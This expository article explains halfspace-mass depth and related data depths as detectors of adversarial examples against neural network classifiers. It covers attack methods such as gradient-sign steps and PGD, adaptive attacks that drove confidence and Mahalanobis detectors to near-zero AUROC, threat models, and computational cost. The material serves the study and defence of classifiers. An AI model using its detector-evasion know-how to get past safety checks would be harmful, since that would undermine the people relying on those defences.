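# Halfspace-mass depth for detecting adversarial examples: the method, its cost, and whether its lack of gradients protects it

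## Adversarial examples, detectors and the idea of data depth

Halfspace-mass depth is one of a family of statistical scores called data depths, which measure how central a point is within a cloud of data. Its values lie between 0 and 1. Since 2022 researchers have used it to protect neural networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. They compute the depth of the numbers that the network produces internally for each input, and treat a low value as a sign of attack. The method combines research on attacks against classifiers with a branch of statistics that developed separately and goes back to John Tukey in the 1970s.

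### How a small change produces a wrong answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described adversarial examples for neural networks. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The search succeeded for every image and every network they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a set of altered pictures as ostriches, although none showed one. The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

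Adversarial changes harm a network's accuracy far more than random noise of the same size. Deliberately chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy on handwritten digits to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and sums the products. If each input number shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift raises the sum, which grows by εmn in total, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 input numbers (roughly a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels) and weights of average size 0.01, an ε of only 0.007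 raises the sum by 10.5. Random noise mostly cancels out because it raises the sum about as often as it lowers it.

Deep networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so the same recipe works with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient gives the rate at which the classifier's error grows as each input number rises. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change the output of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, on a photograph. An ε of 0.1 made another network misclassify 87% of a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common later attack, takes many such steps from a random starting point and stays within ε of the original.

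Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers from the input. The list from a chosen layer is the input's feature vector, and its length d is often several hundred. Each training input is thus a point in d-dimensional space, and the inputs of one class form a cloud. Depth detectors measure where a new point falls relative to that cloud. Szegedy and colleagues found that images scoring highest along a random direction in feature space resembled one another about as clearly as images scoring highest on a single unit. They judged this by eye, but it gives some reason to examine the cloud from arbitrary directions, as several depth functions do.

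### Rejecting inputs instead of correcting them

Most research on defence tries to make the classifier label altered inputs correctly. The main technique, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training data, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of clean images correctly, almost six points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. The robust model's accuracy fell to 75.28% under a standard set of attacks that may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

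A detector rejects suspicious inputs and leaves the classifier unchanged. Colombo, Picot and colleagues built a halfspace-mass depth detector for text in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023). They argue that practitioners usually prefer discarding a doubtful input to correcting it. They also point out that robust training for text covers only certain kinds of attack, such as misspellings, and leaves the model open to others.

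Such a detector scores each input by how suspicious it is and rejects those whose score reaches a threshold. Ordinary inputs have high depth, so a depth detector instead rejects inputs whose depth is at or below the threshold. Defenders can set the threshold using only clean data. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) set it at the 95th percentile of the scores of held-out clean images, which should reject 5% of clean inputs. The detector rejected between 5.1% and 5.6% of fresh test images.

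Suppose that 100 clean and 100 attacked inputs pass through a detector whose suspicion score takes only three values:

| Suspicion score | Clean inputs | Attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 10 |
| Middle | 15 | 30 |
| High | 5 | 60 |

If the detector rejects only inputs with high scores, it catches 60% of the attacks and rejects 5% of the clean inputs, which is its false positive rate. If it also rejects inputs with middle scores, it catches 90% of the attacks, but the false positive rate rises to 20%. Researchers often fix the detection rate at 90% or 95% and report the resulting false positive rate.

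AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random attacked input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, with ties counting half. The 100 attacked and 100 clean inputs in the table form 10,000 pairs. The attacked input scores higher in 8,100 of them and ties in 1,550, so the AUROC is (8,100 + 775) / 10,000, or about 89%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means attacked inputs tend to look more ordinary to the detector than clean ones.

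This detector has an AUROC of 89%, but when it is set to catch 90% of attacks, it also rejects 20% of clean inputs. If one input in a thousand is an attack, it rejects more than 200 clean inputs for each attack it catches.

### What the attacker knows

These figures mean little unless we know what access the attacker had. A white-box attacker can see the inside of a system, including its weights, and compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a survey of detectors by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), treats knowledge of the classifier and knowledge of the detector separately. An attacker may have all the classifier's weights without knowing that a detector is in use. Readers of a detection paper therefore can't tell from the term "white-box attack" alone whether the attacker knew about the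 detector being tested.

A fixed attack aims to mislead only the classifier, while an adaptive attack also aims to mislead the detector, for instance by adding the detector's score to the loss that the attack minimises by gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested detectors against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the defence, one with full access to it, and one who must train a substitute model and hope that attacks on it also work on the original. They considered the unaware attacker so weak that any defence should withstand it. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, wrote that security against such an attacker "is not useful".

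In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask evaluators to assume that the attacker knows the whole defence. The principle comes from cryptography, and the reason for it is that a design that relies on secrecy stops being safe once someone discovers it. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers generated anew for each input, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. Under this standard, surviving ready-made attacks, even strong ones, is weak evidence of robustness, because their designers tuned them against earlier defences.

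Vashagh and Razavi-Far's experiments show how badly a detector can do once the attack takes it into account. One of their comparison detectors flags images on which the classifier has low confidence. Against PGD attacks that optimised this confidence score along with the wrong label, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 2.7%, far below the 50% expected from rejecting inputs at random, and it accepted 99.4% of the successful attacks. They report no fixed-attack figures for this detector, so we don't know how much its performance fell.

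Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection is not much easier than correct classification against a fully informed attacker. Suppose a detector accepts clean inputs with the right label and, for every change up to size ε, either rejects the altered input or labels it correctly. One can then build a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2. If the detector accepts an input, the classifier copies its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within distance ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts, and copies that input's label. The search always finds one because the clean original is within that distance, and the label is right because any input found is within ε of the original.

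The search is far too slow to run in practice, so detection could still be computationally easier than robust classification. Tramèr used the theorem to check whether the results claimed for 14 published detectors were plausible. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. A claim of strong detection against informed attackers therefore deserves about as much suspicion as a claimed breakthrough in robust classification.

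### From the median to data depth

In one dimension, statisticians measure how extreme a value is by its rank. Tukey (1975), in *Mathematics and the Picturing of Data*, defined the depth of a value in a sorted list as its position counted from the nearest end. Among seven sorted values, the smallest and largest have depth 1, and the median has the highest depth, 4.

Points in two or more dimensions have no natural order, as *Polar Depth for Potentially Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) notes in introducing the subject. Ranking each coordinate separately is a poor substitute, because the result changes when one rotates the axes. Tukey's solution was to draw lines through the plane and count the points on one side. The modern definition uses halfspaces. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat cut through the space, and a closed halfspace includes the cut itself. Zuo and Serfling (2000), in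 *General Notions of Statistical Depth Function*, define the Tukey depth of a point x in a distribution P as the smallest share of P in any closed halfspace that contains x:

D(x; P) = inf { P(H) : H is a closed halfspace, x ∈ H }

For a sample x₁, …, xₙ, Ivanovs and Mozharovskyi (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Halfspace Depth*, write this as a search over directions u of length 1:

D(x) = min over u of (1/n) × (number of i with u · (xᵢ − x) ≥ 0)

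A data set might consist of five points in the plane: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Every closed halfspace that contains the origin contains at least three of these points, so the origin has depth 3/5. The halfspace x ≥ 1 contains only (1, 0), so that point has depth 1/5. The point (2, 0) has depth 0 because the halfspace x ≥ 2 contains it but none of the data.

According to *Anomaly detection using data depth* (2022), Tukey depth requires no estimate of the data's covariance, and a few anomalies in the data barely change the depth of the normal points. Its drawbacks, according to the same paper, are that exact calculation requires a lot of computation and that the depth drops to zero immediately outside the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the data. A detector therefore cannot distinguish a point just outside the hull from one far away. This is a problem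 with long feature vectors, because new clean inputs can easily fall outside the hull too.

Statisticians have since proposed many other depths. Zuo and Serfling set out four properties that such a function should have:

- Affine invariance: depth does not change when one shifts the data or applies any invertible linear map to them, such as a rotation or a change of units.
- Maximality at the centre: if the distribution has a centre of symmetry, depth is highest there.
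- Monotonicity: depth never rises as a point moves away from the deepest point along a straight line.
- Vanishing at infinity: depth tends to zero as a point moves infinitely far away.

They proved that Tukey depth has all four properties, but not every plausible definition of depth does. In one dimension, for example, simplicial depth is the chance that a point lies between two randomly drawn data values, endpoints included. If the data are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, the point 1 has a greater simplicial depth (15/25) than the point ½ (12/25), even though 1 is further from the centre.

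The second and third properties give a distribution a single centre, whatever its shape. But a ten-class network may produce ten separate clouds of feature vectors, and a point in the empty space between them could have the greatest depth. Colombo and colleagues avoid this by measuring an input's depth only among training examples of the class that the network has predicted.

### Mahalanobis distance, the established score

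Before depth detectors appeared, researchers already scored feature vectors with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean of the data after rescaling by their covariance. With mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, its square is

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

In one dimension, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. In several dimensions, a deviation of 5 adds much more to the distance along a feature that normally varies by 1 than along one that normally varies by 10. The matrix also accounts for correlation, so if two features usually rise together, the distance is larger when one rises without the other. Zuo and Serfling convert the distance into a depth, 1 / (1 + d²). For symmetric distributions, this depth has all four of their properties when μ is the point of symmetry and both μ and Σ transform along with the data.

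Its weaknesses come from μ and Σ. A few extreme points can move the ordinary mean far from most of the data. The formula is defined only if the mean exists and the covariance matrix has an inverse, as *Central subspace data depth* (2026) states. For a feature vector of 768 numbers, the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate, and with 768 or fewer training examples the usual estimate has no inverse. The distance also describes the data as an ellipsoid. *Multivariate spacings based on data depth* (2008) finds that it captures other shapes less well, though it is easier to compute than depths based on geometry.

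The Mahalanobis distance is also smooth, so an attacker can follow its gradient. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked a simplified version, which rescales each feature separately and ignores correlations, using the gradient of its score. The detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.55%, and it accepted every successful attack. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, its AUROC was 16% and it accepted 97% of them. Colombo and colleagues present halfspace-mass depth as an answer to both problems. It averages over random halfspaces, whereas Tukey depth takes the minimum. It needs no covariance matrix, and they maintain that its lack of a gradient protects it.

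## The mathematics of halfspace-mass depth

Chen, Ting and colleagues (2015), in *Half-space mass*, replaced the minimum in Tukey's definition with an average. The halfspace-mass depth of a point x is

HM(x; P) = E[ P(H) ]

Here P(H) is the share of the distribution P that lies in H, and E is the average over random closed halfspaces H that contain x. Because space is infinite, nearly all possible halfspace boundaries would miss the data. Chen and colleagues therefore count only halfspaces whose boundary passes through R, a closed, convex region large enough to contain all the data.

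Unless a cut passes through x, x lies on exactly one side of it. One can therefore estimate the depth by drawing random cuts through R and averaging the share of the data on x's side.

### The depth in one dimension

On a line, R is an interval from r₁ to r₂ and a cut is a single number s between them. If s is below x, the halfspace that contains x is everything from s upwards. If s is above x, it is everything from s downwards. With s uniform on the interval and Y a random data value, the depth is

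HM(x) = [ ∫ from r₁ to x of P(Y ≥ s) ds + ∫ from x to r₂ of P(Y ≤ s) ds ] / (r₂ − r₁)

Suppose the data are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and s is uniform on [−2, 2]. The cut is equally likely to fall in each of the four gaps between neighbouring data points:

| Gap that contains the cut | Share of data to the left | Share of data to the right |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
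| 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The point 0 is to the right of cuts in the first two gaps and to the left of cuts in the last two, so its depth is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.70. The depth of the point 1 is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.65, and the depth of the point 2 is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.50. The Tukey depths of the same three points are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

Outside the data, Tukey depth is 0 at 3 and everywhere beyond, but halfspace-mass depth stays at 0.50 because the points 2, 3 and 1,000 are all to the right of every cut.

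The two depths also behave differently between data points. Tukey depth depends only on ranks, so it is 0.2 everywhere from just above 1 up to 2. Halfspace-mass depth falls steadily over that interval and is 0.575 at 1.5, because as x increases, more cuts leave it on the side with less data.

### From one dimension to many

In d dimensions a cut consists of a direction u and a cut point s, and it separates the points with u · y ≥ s from the rest. Once u is fixed, only the projections u · y matter, and these are ordinary numbers. The depth in d dimensions is therefore an average of one-dimensional depths:

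HM(x) = average over directions u of HMᵤ(u · x)

HMᵤ is the one-dimensional depth calculated from the data's projections onto u.

The definition does not fully specify how to average over halfspaces. Chen and colleagues describe every halfspace as equally likely, but this does not determine how often each direction should be drawn when R is wider in some directions than in others. Their algorithm draws a direction uniformly, then a cut point uniformly from a range based on the projected data. Colombo and colleagues define the depth with an unspecified probability measure Q over the halfspaces that contain x, which allows directions to be drawn uniformly or non-uniformly.

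### Concavity and the deepest point

In their first theorem, Chen and colleagues prove that the depth is concave inside R, so it has no separate local peaks there. Along the line segment between any two points of R, the depth is never lower than the linear interpolation between its values at the endpoints.

The proof starts in one dimension. When x moves a tiny step to the right, it crosses only the cuts within that step. For those cuts, x moves from the left side, which holds a share F(x) of the data, to the right side, which holds 1 − F(x). The slope of the depth is (1 − 2F(x)) / (r₂ − r₁). F(x) never decreases as x moves right, so the slope never increases and the depth is concave. In the example, the slope is −0.05 between 0 and 1 and −0.15 between 1 and 2. The slope goes from positive to negative at the median, so the median is the deepest point.

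In d dimensions, each HMᵤ is concave along u and constant perpendicular to it. An average of concave functions is concave, which completes the proof. The argument works for any fixed weighting of the directions.

Concavity can fail outside R. In the five-point example, the depths at 1, 2 and 3 are 0.65, 0.50 and 0.50. Concavity would require the depth at 2, one unit beyond the data, to be at least 0.575, the average of the depths at 1 and 3.

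The second theorem states that the deepest point is unique. Suppose two points tied for the greatest depth. By concavity, every point on the segment between them would tie as well. This can happen only if, in almost every direction, the one-dimensional depth is linear between their projections, which means that no data project between them. But if the data do not all lie on one line, some directions place data between the two projections, which is a contradiction.

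The condition about the line is necessary. If the data are −2, −1, 1 and 2, every point from −1 to 1 has the same depth. With Tukey depth, several points can share the maximum in any dimension.

A single peak is also a limitation, and Chen and colleagues accept that density-based detectors will do better on data with several clusters.

### Resistance to planted data

The third theorem concerns the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of planted points that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. A single planted point is enough to do this to the ordinary mean. No sensible estimate of location can have a breakdown point above one half, because beyond that the planted points outnumber the real ones.

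Chen and colleagues prove that the deepest point comes as close to this limit as possible. With n genuine points, its breakdown point exceeds (n − 1) / (2n − 1). This bound is 49.7% for n = 100 and approaches one half as n grows.

To see why, suppose we add n − 1 planted points to n genuine ones. In any direction, the median of the combined projections must fall within the range of the genuine ones, since otherwise more than half of all points would be on one side of it. The one-dimensional depth peaks at that median. If the deepest point were extremely far from the genuine points, they would span only a tiny angle as seen from it, and it would project outside their range in almost every direction. A small step towards them would then raise the one-dimensional depth in almost every direction, and so raise the average, which means the point could not have been the deepest.

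Tukey's median is less resistant to outliers. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) shows that its breakdown point is at least 1/(d + 1) and can reach 1/3 for symmetric data. With 768 features, the general lower bound is only 0.13% of the data.

The theorem protects only the location of the deepest point, not the scores of other points, which a detector depends on. If someone adds four points at 1,000 to the five-point example and R grows to include them, the deepest point moves only from 0 to 2. But the difference in depth between 0 and −2 shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.001. A new point at 10, well outside the genuine data, then scores slightly higher than the genuine point −2.

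### More dimensions than data points

The fourth property concerns data with too few points to fill the space. Any n points lie in a flat subspace of at most n − 1 dimensions, just as three points always lie in a plane. If n is no larger than d, the convex hull of the data therefore has zero volume, and practically every new point lies outside it. A cut through such a point can leave all the data on one side, so the point's Tukey depth is zero. With 768 features in a network layer and 500 training examples in a class, the depth would be zero for practically every input, clean or attacked.

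Castellanos and Mozharovskyi (2025) prove in *Data Depth as a Risk* that Tukey depth measures how badly the best linear classifier separates x from the data. With enough dimensions, a linear classifier can separate any new point perfectly, so the depth falls to zero for the same reason that an overly flexible model overfits.

*Some intriguing properties of Tukey's half-space depth* (2012) proves that in infinitely many dimensions, this depth is zero almost everywhere for some common distributions. This is true even for the depth calculated from the distribution itself rather than from a sample, so unlimited data may not help. The centre of such a distribution can still have a depth of one half.

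Halfspace-mass depth avoids the collapse because it averages over random cuts instead of searching for the worst one. Even if some direction separates x from the data, x will often project among the data along a random direction, so the average still reflects how central x is. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four points on a line in the plane. Tukey depth is zero everywhere off the line segment, while halfspace-mass depth ranks almost every location by its closeness to the centre.

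They support this fourth property with the picture and an explanation but give no proof. The concavity theorem does not prove it either, because it applies only inside R. When the data has fewer points than dimensions, the convex hull has zero volume, and so does R if the algorithm scales it from the hull. The theorem then does not cover a typical new input.

Ivanovs and Mozharovskyi repair Tukey depth in another way. They still take the minimum over directions, but for each direction they first move the nearest data to x's side of the cut until the total movement, measured as share of data times distance, reaches a fixed limit δ. The resulting depth is continuous, stays above zero outside the hull, and approaches ordinary Tukey depth as δ shrinks to zero. They also show that ordinary Tukey depth tends to come out too low in a limited sample, because the minimum falls in directions where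 the sample happens to be sparse.

### Accuracy on anomaly-detection benchmarks

Chen and colleagues compared the scores on nine public data sets with labelled anomalies. They calculated each depth from the whole data set, anomalies included, and ranked the points from shallow to deep. Both halfspace methods used 5,000 random halfspaces, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Data set | Points | Dimensions | Anomalies | AUROC, halfspace-mass | AUROC, Tukey |
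|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulcross | 262,144 | 4 | 10% | 100% | 86% |
| Satellite | 6,435 | 36 | 31.6% | 61% | 57% |
| Shuttle | 49,097 | 9 | 7.15% | 99% | 92% |
| Smtp | 95,156 | 3 | 0.03% | 77% | 83% |
| Isolet | 7,797 | 617 | 3.85% | 82% | 68% |
| Mfeat | 2,000 | 649 | 10% | 92% | 56% |
| Covertype | 286,048 | 10 | 0.96% | 87% | 92% |
| Http | 567,497 | 3 | 0.39% | 100% | 99% |
| Dbworld | 64 | 4,702 | 45.31% | 78% | 53% |

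The largest gains are on the three data sets with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which most resemble the feature vectors of a neural network. Of these, only Dbworld has more dimensions than points, so a hull of zero volume cannot explain the gains on Isolet and Mfeat. Chen and colleagues attribute those to a milder form of the same problem, in which adding dimensions puts more of the data on the surface of the hull, where Tukey depth gives every point the same lowest score.

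The Tukey scores in the comparison are approximations, because in 617 dimensions the minimum over 5,000 random halfspaces can be well above the true minimum. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the same kind of random cuts. This is a fair practical test, but it gives less evidence about exact Tukey depth.

Tukey depth detected anomalies better than halfspace-mass depth on Smtp and Covertype. On Smtp, the anomalies sit in one corner of the data space, close to a dense cluster of normal points. Tukey depth gives them the lowest score because they are on the edge, but halfspace-mass depth gives them a higher one because they are nearer the centre than other points on the edge. Chen and colleagues suspect a similar cause on Covertype, but they couldn't plot its ten dimensions to check. Halfspace-mass depth might likewise miss an adversarial input whose features lie just past the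 near edge of a class.

The comparison also included L2 depth, a simpler score equal to 1 / (1 + the average distance from x to the data points). On every data set, its AUROC was equal to that of halfspace-mass depth or up to two percentage points higher. Averaging over halfspaces was therefore no more accurate than averaging distances, and Chen and colleagues base their argument against L2 depth on its running time.

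A version that needs less computation uses a fresh random sample of n_s = 10 points for each cut. It did about as well on seven of the nine data sets, and slightly better on Isolet (85%) and Mfeat (93%), but it fell to 78% on Covertype.

### The range of the cut points

The parameter λ sets how widely the cut points spread. For each direction, the algorithm finds the range of the sampled training points' projections and draws the cut point uniformly from an interval with the same midpoint and λ times the width. With λ = 1, the interval is the range itself. Chen and colleagues state that λ should be at least 1, since the theorems rely on a region R that covers the data.

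They use a larger λ when samples are small. In a clustering experiment with five points per cut, they set λ to 3 for artificial data and 1.6 for real data so that the cuts would reach points outside the sample's range. The clustering method assigns each point to the cluster in which it is deepest, so it needs meaningful scores outside each cluster's hull. They report that Tukey depth could not be used for this method.

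Colombo and colleagues set λ = 0.5 in their text detector, with n_s = 32 and K = 10,000 halfspaces. Every cut point therefore falls in the middle half of its sample's range, and the region the cut points cover no longer contains the data. They justify these settings by saying that the approximation is not very sensitive to its parameters.

The five-point example shows what changes with λ:

| Point | Tukey depth | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
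|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With λ = 0.5, the data point 1 and a point a thousand units away get the same score, but the scores of the points 0 and 1 differ by 0.10, twice as much as with λ = 1. A small λ therefore increases differences in score near the centre but removes them near the edge, where one would expect attacks. With λ = 2, the score keeps falling until the point 4.

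Colombo and colleagues choose cut points so that every halfspace holds at least one training example, because they consider empty halfspaces uninformative. An empty halfspace gives no information about how the training data are spread, but its cut can still separate test points. In the example, a cut at 2.5 has all the data on one side and separates a test point at 2 from one at 3. Cuts like this produce the differences in the last column of the table between 2 and 4.

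The loss is less severe in many dimensions than on a line. A displaced point may lie beyond the cut points in some directions and among them in others. Most random directions are nearly perpendicular to any given displacement. In 768 dimensions, a shift of length r typically moves a projection by only about r/28, so a point can be well outside the convex hull while most of its projections stay within range.

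Even so, a low λ discards information about how far out many inputs lie. Once an input projects beyond the range of cut points in a given direction, moving it further out doesn't change that direction's contribution to its depth. If the projections of clean features are roughly normal, the largest of 32 values averages about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of clean inputs project beyond the range when λ = 1. When λ = 0.5, the range ends at about 1.03 standard deviations, and about 30% project beyond it.

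Halfspace-mass depth also does not approach zero at great distances, so it lacks one of the four standard properties of a depth function, vanishing at infinity. If two points are extremely far away in opposite directions, almost every cut separates them. The shares of data on the two sides of a cut add up to 1, so the two points' depths add up to about 1, and at least one of them must be about one half or more.

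When the data are lopsided, a point far outside them can have a greater depth than a training point. If the data are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 and λ = 1, the deepest point, 2, has a depth of 0.77. A point at −1,000 has a depth of 0.71, while the training point 14 has a depth of 0.29. Averaging over many directions should reduce this effect, since random projections of long feature vectors are often fairly symmetric.

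### Integrated rank-weighted depth

A close relative of halfspace-mass depth handles distant points differently. Ramsay, Durocher and Leblanc (2019), in *Integrated rank-weighted depth*, also average over directions, but what they average is one-dimensional Tukey depth:

IRW(x) = average over directions u of min{ P(u · Y ≤ u · x), P(u · Y ≥ u · x) }

In each direction, the cut passes through x, and the score is the smaller of the shares of the data on its two sides. There is no range of cut points to choose, so the method has no counterpart of λ. A direction contributes zero when x projects outside the data, so the depth vanishes at infinity. It can still be positive just outside the convex hull, because x projects among the data in other directions. On a line there is only one direction, so the depth equals Tukey's.

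Clémençon, Mozharovskyi and Staerman (2023), in *Affine invariant integrated rank-weighted statistical depth*, point out that averaging also makes the score less sensitive to noisy directions than Tukey's minimum, which may depend on a single direction. They consider the score's dependence on the coordinate system its main flaw. In their example with three data points, (0, 1) and (3, 2) both have a depth of 0.25. Doubling all the vertical coordinates lowers the depth of the first point and raises that of the second, although the data are otherwise unchanged.

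Halfspace-mass depth with uniform directions has the same weakness. If one feature is measured in units a thousand times smaller, its values become a thousand times larger, so it dominates nearly every random projection and the depth reflects little else. The Mahalanobis distance does not have this problem because it rescales the data by their covariance.

Clémençon and colleagues correct integrated rank-weighted depth by transforming the data so that all features are uncorrelated and have equal variance before computing the depth. The corrected version satisfies all four standard properties, but the transformation requires the inverse of the covariance matrix. If the matrix has no inverse, they recommend reducing the number of dimensions first. Halfspace-mass depth doesn't use the covariance matrix, but its score depends on how the network scales its features.

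### Contaminated training data and altered inputs

In the literature on depth, "robust" mainly means resistant to bad training data. Chen and colleagues' breakdown theorem concerns this kind of robustness, and their experiments also test it, because they calculate the depth from data that includes the anomalies. In one artificial example, they add a dense cluster of anomalies to a sparse cluster of normal points. The contours of Tukey depth stretch towards the anomalies, while those of halfspace-mass depth stay centred on the normal cluster. Castellanos and Mozharovskyi also describe depths as withstanding contamination in the training data.

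The breakdown theorem bounds how far the deepest point moves when the training data change. An attacker who makes adversarial examples leaves the training data alone and changes the input x. The theorem does not limit how much this change can raise the depth of x, so a detector with a breakdown point of one half could still accept every attack.

A guarantee for altered inputs would have to limit how fast the score changes with x. Castellanos and Mozharovskyi prove such a limit for some of their own depths, including one based on logistic regression. For halfspace-mass depth in one dimension, the slope formula implies that moving x by a distance t changes the exact depth by at most t / (r₂ − r₁). But this bound applies to changes in the features, and the attacker changes pixels or words. The network can turn a small change in the input into a large change in the features, so the bound would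 be useful only together with a limit on how much the network amplifies changes.

Concavity may even help an attacker. Inside R the exact depth has a single peak, so an attacker who keeps moving the feature vector in directions that increase the depth cannot get stuck at a lower one. However, the input must still be misclassified, the network makes the relation between pixels and depth far from concave, and feature vectors may lie outside R. These obstacles do not come from the four properties that Chen and colleagues describe, so the claim that the depth resists attack at test time rests on how hard it is to find a direction that increases the depth when the computed score has no usable gradient.

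## Computational cost: complexity and measured running times

A detector scores every input that reaches the network, so its depth function must be fast to compute. Exact Tukey depth is generally slow to compute when feature vectors have more than a few dimensions. Halfspace-mass depth is much faster because it is an average, which can be estimated from a random sample.

### Why exact Tukey depth is out of reach

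To compute the Tukey depth of x, one can shift the data to put x at the origin and then find the hyperplane through the origin with the most points strictly on one side. If that side holds m of the n points, the depth is (n − m)/n. In the five-point example in the plane, no line through the origin has more than two points strictly on one side, so the depth of the origin is (5 − 2)/5 = 3/5.

Computer scientists know this search as the densest hemisphere problem. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) notes that the two problems are identical when the data contain no special alignments. Johnson and Preparata's *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* (1978) proved that the problem is NP-complete if both the number of points and the number of dimensions can grow, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve many other famous problems that have no known efficient algorithm.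 The question came from political science, where each point represents a voter's preferences on d issues and the best hemisphere indicates a position that a majority would probably support.

The proof translates a known NP-complete problem into points. The problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy at least N of a list of conditions, such as "A or not B". The sign of each main coordinate of a direction gives the value of one variable. Two large groups of points force these coordinates to be clearly positive or negative. Each condition adds one more point, which can lie in the hemisphere only if the condition holds. A hemisphere with enough points therefore exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies at least N conditions. Because each variable needs its own dimension, the proof does not rule out fast algorithms when d is small and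 fixed.

Johnson and Preparata also gave an algorithm that takes about n^(d−1) log n steps, and they recommended it for d up to about 4. Dyckerhoff and Mozharovskyi (2014), in *Exact computation of the halfspace depth*, showed that it is enough to check a finite set of directions determined by the data. In one version of their method, every set of d − 1 data points, together with x, fixes one cut to check. With 500 data points, there are 2.6 billion such sets in 5 dimensions and about 5 × 10¹⁸ in 10. At a billion cuts per second, a single query in 10 dimensions would take about 160 years.

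Checking whether the depth is exactly zero is much easier than computing it. Johnson and Preparata note that checking whether one hemisphere can hold all the points is equivalent to linear programming, which computers solve routinely. This check is little help to a detector with fewer training examples than features, because the depth is then zero for practically every input.

Recent research has not removed the exponential growth. *From Ham-Sandwich to Centerpoints* (2026) presents a new algorithm for finding a centerpoint, a point with a Tukey depth of at least 1/(d + 1). The algorithm extends earlier methods from finite sets of points to distributions spread over polytopes (solid shapes with flat faces), but it runs in polynomial time only when the dimension is fixed. *Discriminating Tail Behavior Using Halfspace Depths* (2025) still calls computing depth functions a significant challenge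 and uses an approximation for large data sets.

### Approximating a minimum with random directions

The usual approximation of Tukey depth draws random directions, finds the one-dimensional depth of x in each, and keeps the smallest value. Cuesta-Albertos and Nieto-Reyes (2007), in *The random Tukey depth*, proposed this approximation as a depth in its own right. They reported that a very small number of directions was enough to give results similar to those of other depths in their comparisons. According to *Depth and depth-based classification with R-package ddalpha* (2016), the cost for one point is proportional to the number of directions times n times d.

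The smallest value found can never be below the true depth, but it can be far above it if no random direction comes close to the worst one. Nagy, Dyckerhoff and Mozharovskyi (2019), in *Uniform convergence rates for the approximated halfspace and projection depth*, calculated how large this error can be at the worst-placed point. For a normal distribution, where depth never exceeds 0.5, they obtained these bounds:

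| Random directions | d = 2 | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.135 | 0.270 | 0.409 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0.143 |
| 100,000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.100 |

Nagy and colleagues found that the bounds closely matched their simulations. In 20 dimensions, using ten times as many directions reduces the error only from 0.143 to 0.100. They conclude that above five dimensions, a reasonable number of random directions does not give enough precision for practical use. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 10,000 random directions to any chosen direction is typically about 82 degrees away from it.

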